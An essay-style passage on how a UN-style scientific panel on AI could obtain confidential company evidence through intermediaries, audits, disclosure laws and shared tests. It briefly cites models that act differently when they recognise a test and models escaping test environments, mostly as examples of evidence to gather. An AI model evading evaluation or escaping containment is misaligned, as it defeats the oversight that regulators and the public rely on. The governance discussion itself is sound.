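Two reports now exist, but they differ somewhat from the intended pair, since the UN Panel also reports yearly and governments do not approve its text. A second report does not give a panel access to company files. To provide access, Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries, which would receive test results, usage statistics and similar material from companies under agreed rules, then filter, combine or anonymise it. The panel would see only the processed version, which it could publish. To encourage accurate reporting, they mention reporting requirements and safe harbours, which shield companies from some of the legal consequences of what they disclose, but they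 leave the details to others.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom wanted a trusted third party for AI like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation send NASA confidential accounts of near misses and mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before releasing them, and the aviation regulator limits the penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations. The workshop participants wanted a body outside both government and industry. NASA is a government agency, but it does not license pilots or fine airlines.

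An AI scheme could, like aviation's, separate the body that collects reports from the body that punishes, but anonymity would be much harder to copy. A near miss could have involved any of thousands of crews. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of how a model escaped its test environment could identify the developer without naming it. Aviation reports also come from individuals. An AI scheme that took reports from engineers would not depend on what their employers chose to share, but the engineers would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators.

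### Safety institutes

Pouget and colleagues thought that AI safety institutes could act as intermediaries, since they have technical staff and close contact with developers. They added that an institute with regulatory powers might have a different relationship with companies. A company may speak more freely to a body that cannot fine it, but that body cannot force the company to answer.

An institute's agreement with a developer would determine what the institute could see and what it could pass on to the panel. The simplest arrangement might be for the panel to send the institute written questions. It could ask, for example, whether any model the institute had tested before release had behaved differently when it recognised a test. It could then publish the question and the answer under the institute's name, so readers would at least know how the panel got the information.

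However, the institute may know less than the panel supposes. If developers choose what to show government testers, as the UN Panel says they largely do, the institute passes on evidence the companies selected, under a government's name. Institutes also answer to their own governments, and most countries have no such institute.

### Outside auditors

Unlike an intermediary, an auditor can look for evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would interview staff and study training processes, internal decisions and the company's use of computing power. They would also have white-box access, which would let them examine a model's internal workings. Black-box access only lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, much as a paying customer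 can.

For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team would read documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Alternatively, an AI system would summarise material that the company could not share directly, though someone would have to check the summary.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Any audit that a panel could cite today would therefore still depend a good deal on the company's word.

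The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for licensed evaluators. The company and the body that oversees the evaluators would receive everything, policymakers would receive anonymous findings combined from many evaluations, and the public would receive a statement of what the evaluators had examined, the result and its limits. Neither scheme gives a scientific panel the full report. A panel could cite the public version, as it now cites companies' own safety reports, but an independent auditor or evaluator would have seen the evidence behind it.

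Companies might still show auditors only what suited them. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that such an evaluator would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They want evaluators to record, before testing starts, what evidence they need, and an arbitrator to make binding decisions when a company objects. Evaluators could also return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company could not pass by withholding information. A panel could adopt this last idea without a new law by publishing what it asked each company for and what it did not receive. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that an IPCC-style panel on information technology could press companies to share data with independent researchers.

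Brundage and colleagues respond to the objection about trade secrets by arguing that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. This is a good answer for documents but less reassuring for a model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone who stole them could run the model.

A scientific panel may find it harder to get permission to publish company-held evidence than to see it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. According to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions over publishing the findings had already arisen.

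### Disclosure laws

These arrangements mostly depend on a company's consent, but a law could require companies to share evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office also receives summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries come close to the evidence outsiders most lack, but the law does not make them public. From 2027 the office must report each year on incidents in anonymised and combined form, and a panel could cite that report like any other government publication. Jackson and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, so different companies' assessments may not be comparable.

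New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Illinois's SB 315, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. Private auditors, who must be financially independent of the developers, will therefore see the evidence. California passed another law, SB 813, in September 2026, which sets up official recognition for independent evaluators but does not require developers to use them.

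The European Union has the strongest powers. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) explains that under the AI Act, the AI Office can require information from the providers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so, and providers can face fines. The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can ask the European Commission to demand information the panel needs. This panel is probably the closest thing to an expert body with a legal route to company-held evidence. But it serves a regulator, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover what it learns, so its members could not simply hand a developer's test results to the UN Panel.

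Legislators could give a panel its own right to request data, modelled on another European law, the Digital Services Act. That law lets researchers request data from large online platforms if they can show that the request is necessary and proportionate, though the platform may offer other data instead. A panel with a similar right could ask its own questions rather than wait for what regulators chose to pass on. But legislators would have to create the right country by country, and it would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

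### A research body with its own access to models

Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project whose researchers would study advanced models directly. The project would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and have its own engineers and computing power. Developers would give it access to their models under agreements. Its staff would publish results useful for safety, which a panel could then assess. Ho and colleagues thought the project and their IPCC-like commission made "an obvious pairing", and that either could gradually take on the other's work. A merged body would need outside reviewers for its research because it would otherwise be judging its own results, which the IPCC avoids by doing no research.

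Giving researchers access to a model creates a serious risk of theft. They might copy its weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing information between teams and reviewing work internally. They also note that researchers can develop many safety tests through an API, a connection that lets them use a model without holding a copy. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights but may not require the newest model.

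That is a sensible compromise for general research, but it gives a panel little help with the unreleased systems that outsiders know least about. Developers would have to agree to take part and could refuse access to a particular model. Ho and colleagues also worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where being close to development may help their work.

### Industry experts as panel members

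A panel can also recruit industry experts. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has several assessment panels. Ho and colleagues cite the one on atmospheric science as a model for AI, but the one on technology and economics is more relevant to company-held knowledge. That panel and its technical committees include experts from industries such as refrigeration and fire protection, who know from experience which substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals work. They contribute practical judgement more than confidential documents, and rival firms can contradict anyone who wrongly claims that a substitute is impossible.

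AI engineers could similarly tell a panel which published claims are out of date or which tests nobody in the industry trusts. But a chemical company could profit from selling a substitute, whereas an AI developer has little to gain from revealing that its model failed a safety test.

To limit the conflict of interest, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would bar people with current industry ties from the main expert committee but allow up to three in each working group of 15 to 20. An industry council would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Morse, Trager and Lall argue that people in the industry know most about AI's capabilities and risks and may be more willing to share that knowledge if the meetings are regular. But a panel that followed the IPCC's ban on citing personal communications could use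 these conversations only to find evidence it could cite.

The UN included industry in its main group. Four of the UN Panel's 40 experts hold primary positions at big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued in July that the Panel had not settled how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

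Auditors face the same objection, especially if the companies they examine pay them. Kalkar and colleagues note that the few qualified evaluators often share professional and social circles with developers' staff. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry, and stop companies from seeking out auditors likely to favor them. Such rules reduce auditors' dependence on the companies but cannot end it while the companies control the evidence.

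### Members from rival states

The UN Panel includes two members from the United States, two from China and one each from Russia and Iran. An American developer would hesitate to show all of them how its model might help with a cyberattack, and the American government might forbid the disclosure. Chinese developers would have similar worries.

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which general findings circulate widely and only trusted technical bodies see the details. A panel could apply this internally by letting only a small group of members with security clearance read the evidence. The other members would then have to endorse findings without seeing the evidence behind them, and a Chinese scientist might reasonably decline to vouch for an American group's account of an American model.

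Excluding rival states would make confidentiality easier but would defeat much of the purpose. Pouget and colleagues considered it an "absolute minimum" that the countries most involved in advanced AI take part. A more promising arrangement is for the whole panel to agree on a test, which each country's institute would then run on its own companies' models, reporting only the results. Members would know what the test was but would have to trust rival governments to run it honestly. Evidence about jobs or education is less sensitive, so the problem largely disappears for those questions.

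### Conclusions that readers cannot check

Under all these arrangements, a few people see evidence that most readers never will. IPCC reviewers can obtain any unpublished source an author cites and check whether it supports the claim. If a panel promises a company confidentiality, it gives up that check, and readers have to trust the people who saw the evidence.

Combining companies' figures does little to keep each one confidential when there are few companies. Suppose two developers each tell an intermediary how many times a model escaped its test environment, and the panel publishes the average, 6. If the first developer reported 4, it can work out that the total was 12 and that its competitor reported 8. If either company has published its own figure, anyone can work out the other's.

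Adding a third company to the average gives only limited protection. If the average of three is 10 and one company reported 28, that company knows the other two reported 2 between them, so neither reported more than 2. Two companies that shared their figures with each other could work out the third's exactly. Changes in membership can also reveal figures. If two companies averaged 6 last year and the average rises to 9 when a third joins, the newcomer reported 15, provided that the others' figures have not changed.

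An intermediary could add a random amount to the average, but with two or three companies, an amount large enough to hide one company's figure would make the average nearly useless. Averages can also hide important differences between companies. Two companies with 6 escapes each have the same average as one with none and one with 12, but in the second case one company has a serious problem that the other has avoided.

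A panel could instead publish a conclusion without figures, signed by the experts who had seen the evidence. They could also state what they had examined, what the company had refused to show them and whether anyone disagreed. The public statement that Kalkar and colleagues propose would include much of this information. Signing would put the experts' reputations behind the conclusion and make it harder to fabricate, but honest experts can misread evidence, and readers would have no way to find the mistake.

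Repeating the test would catch some mistakes. The panel could choose a second team to run it without knowing the first team's result, then publish whether the results matched. Paskov and colleagues explain that this requires secure access to the test's data and code and a record of the conditions. The teams would also need to run the test many times, because a model's score on the same questions can vary between runs.

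Agreement between the teams would show that the measurement was reliable, but not that it measured the right thing. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content but did not account for the fact that users could cheaply remove the safeguards. A second team could have repeated Meta's test perfectly and missed the same danger. Both teams might also have to rely on the company to give them the right version of the model.

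Delayed publication would eventually let anyone check the panel's conclusion against the evidence. A company would deposit its evidence with the panel's secretariat when the panel reached its conclusion, and the secretariat would release it after, say, two years. Commercial secrets often lose value in that time, and OpenAI's loss record included models from as far back as 2022. Experts would also have a reason to be careful if they knew that others would later read the same documents. Some material, such as instructions for making a weapon, would have to stay secret for much longer. Two years is also a long time in AI, so governments would often have acted on the conclusion before anyone outside could test it.
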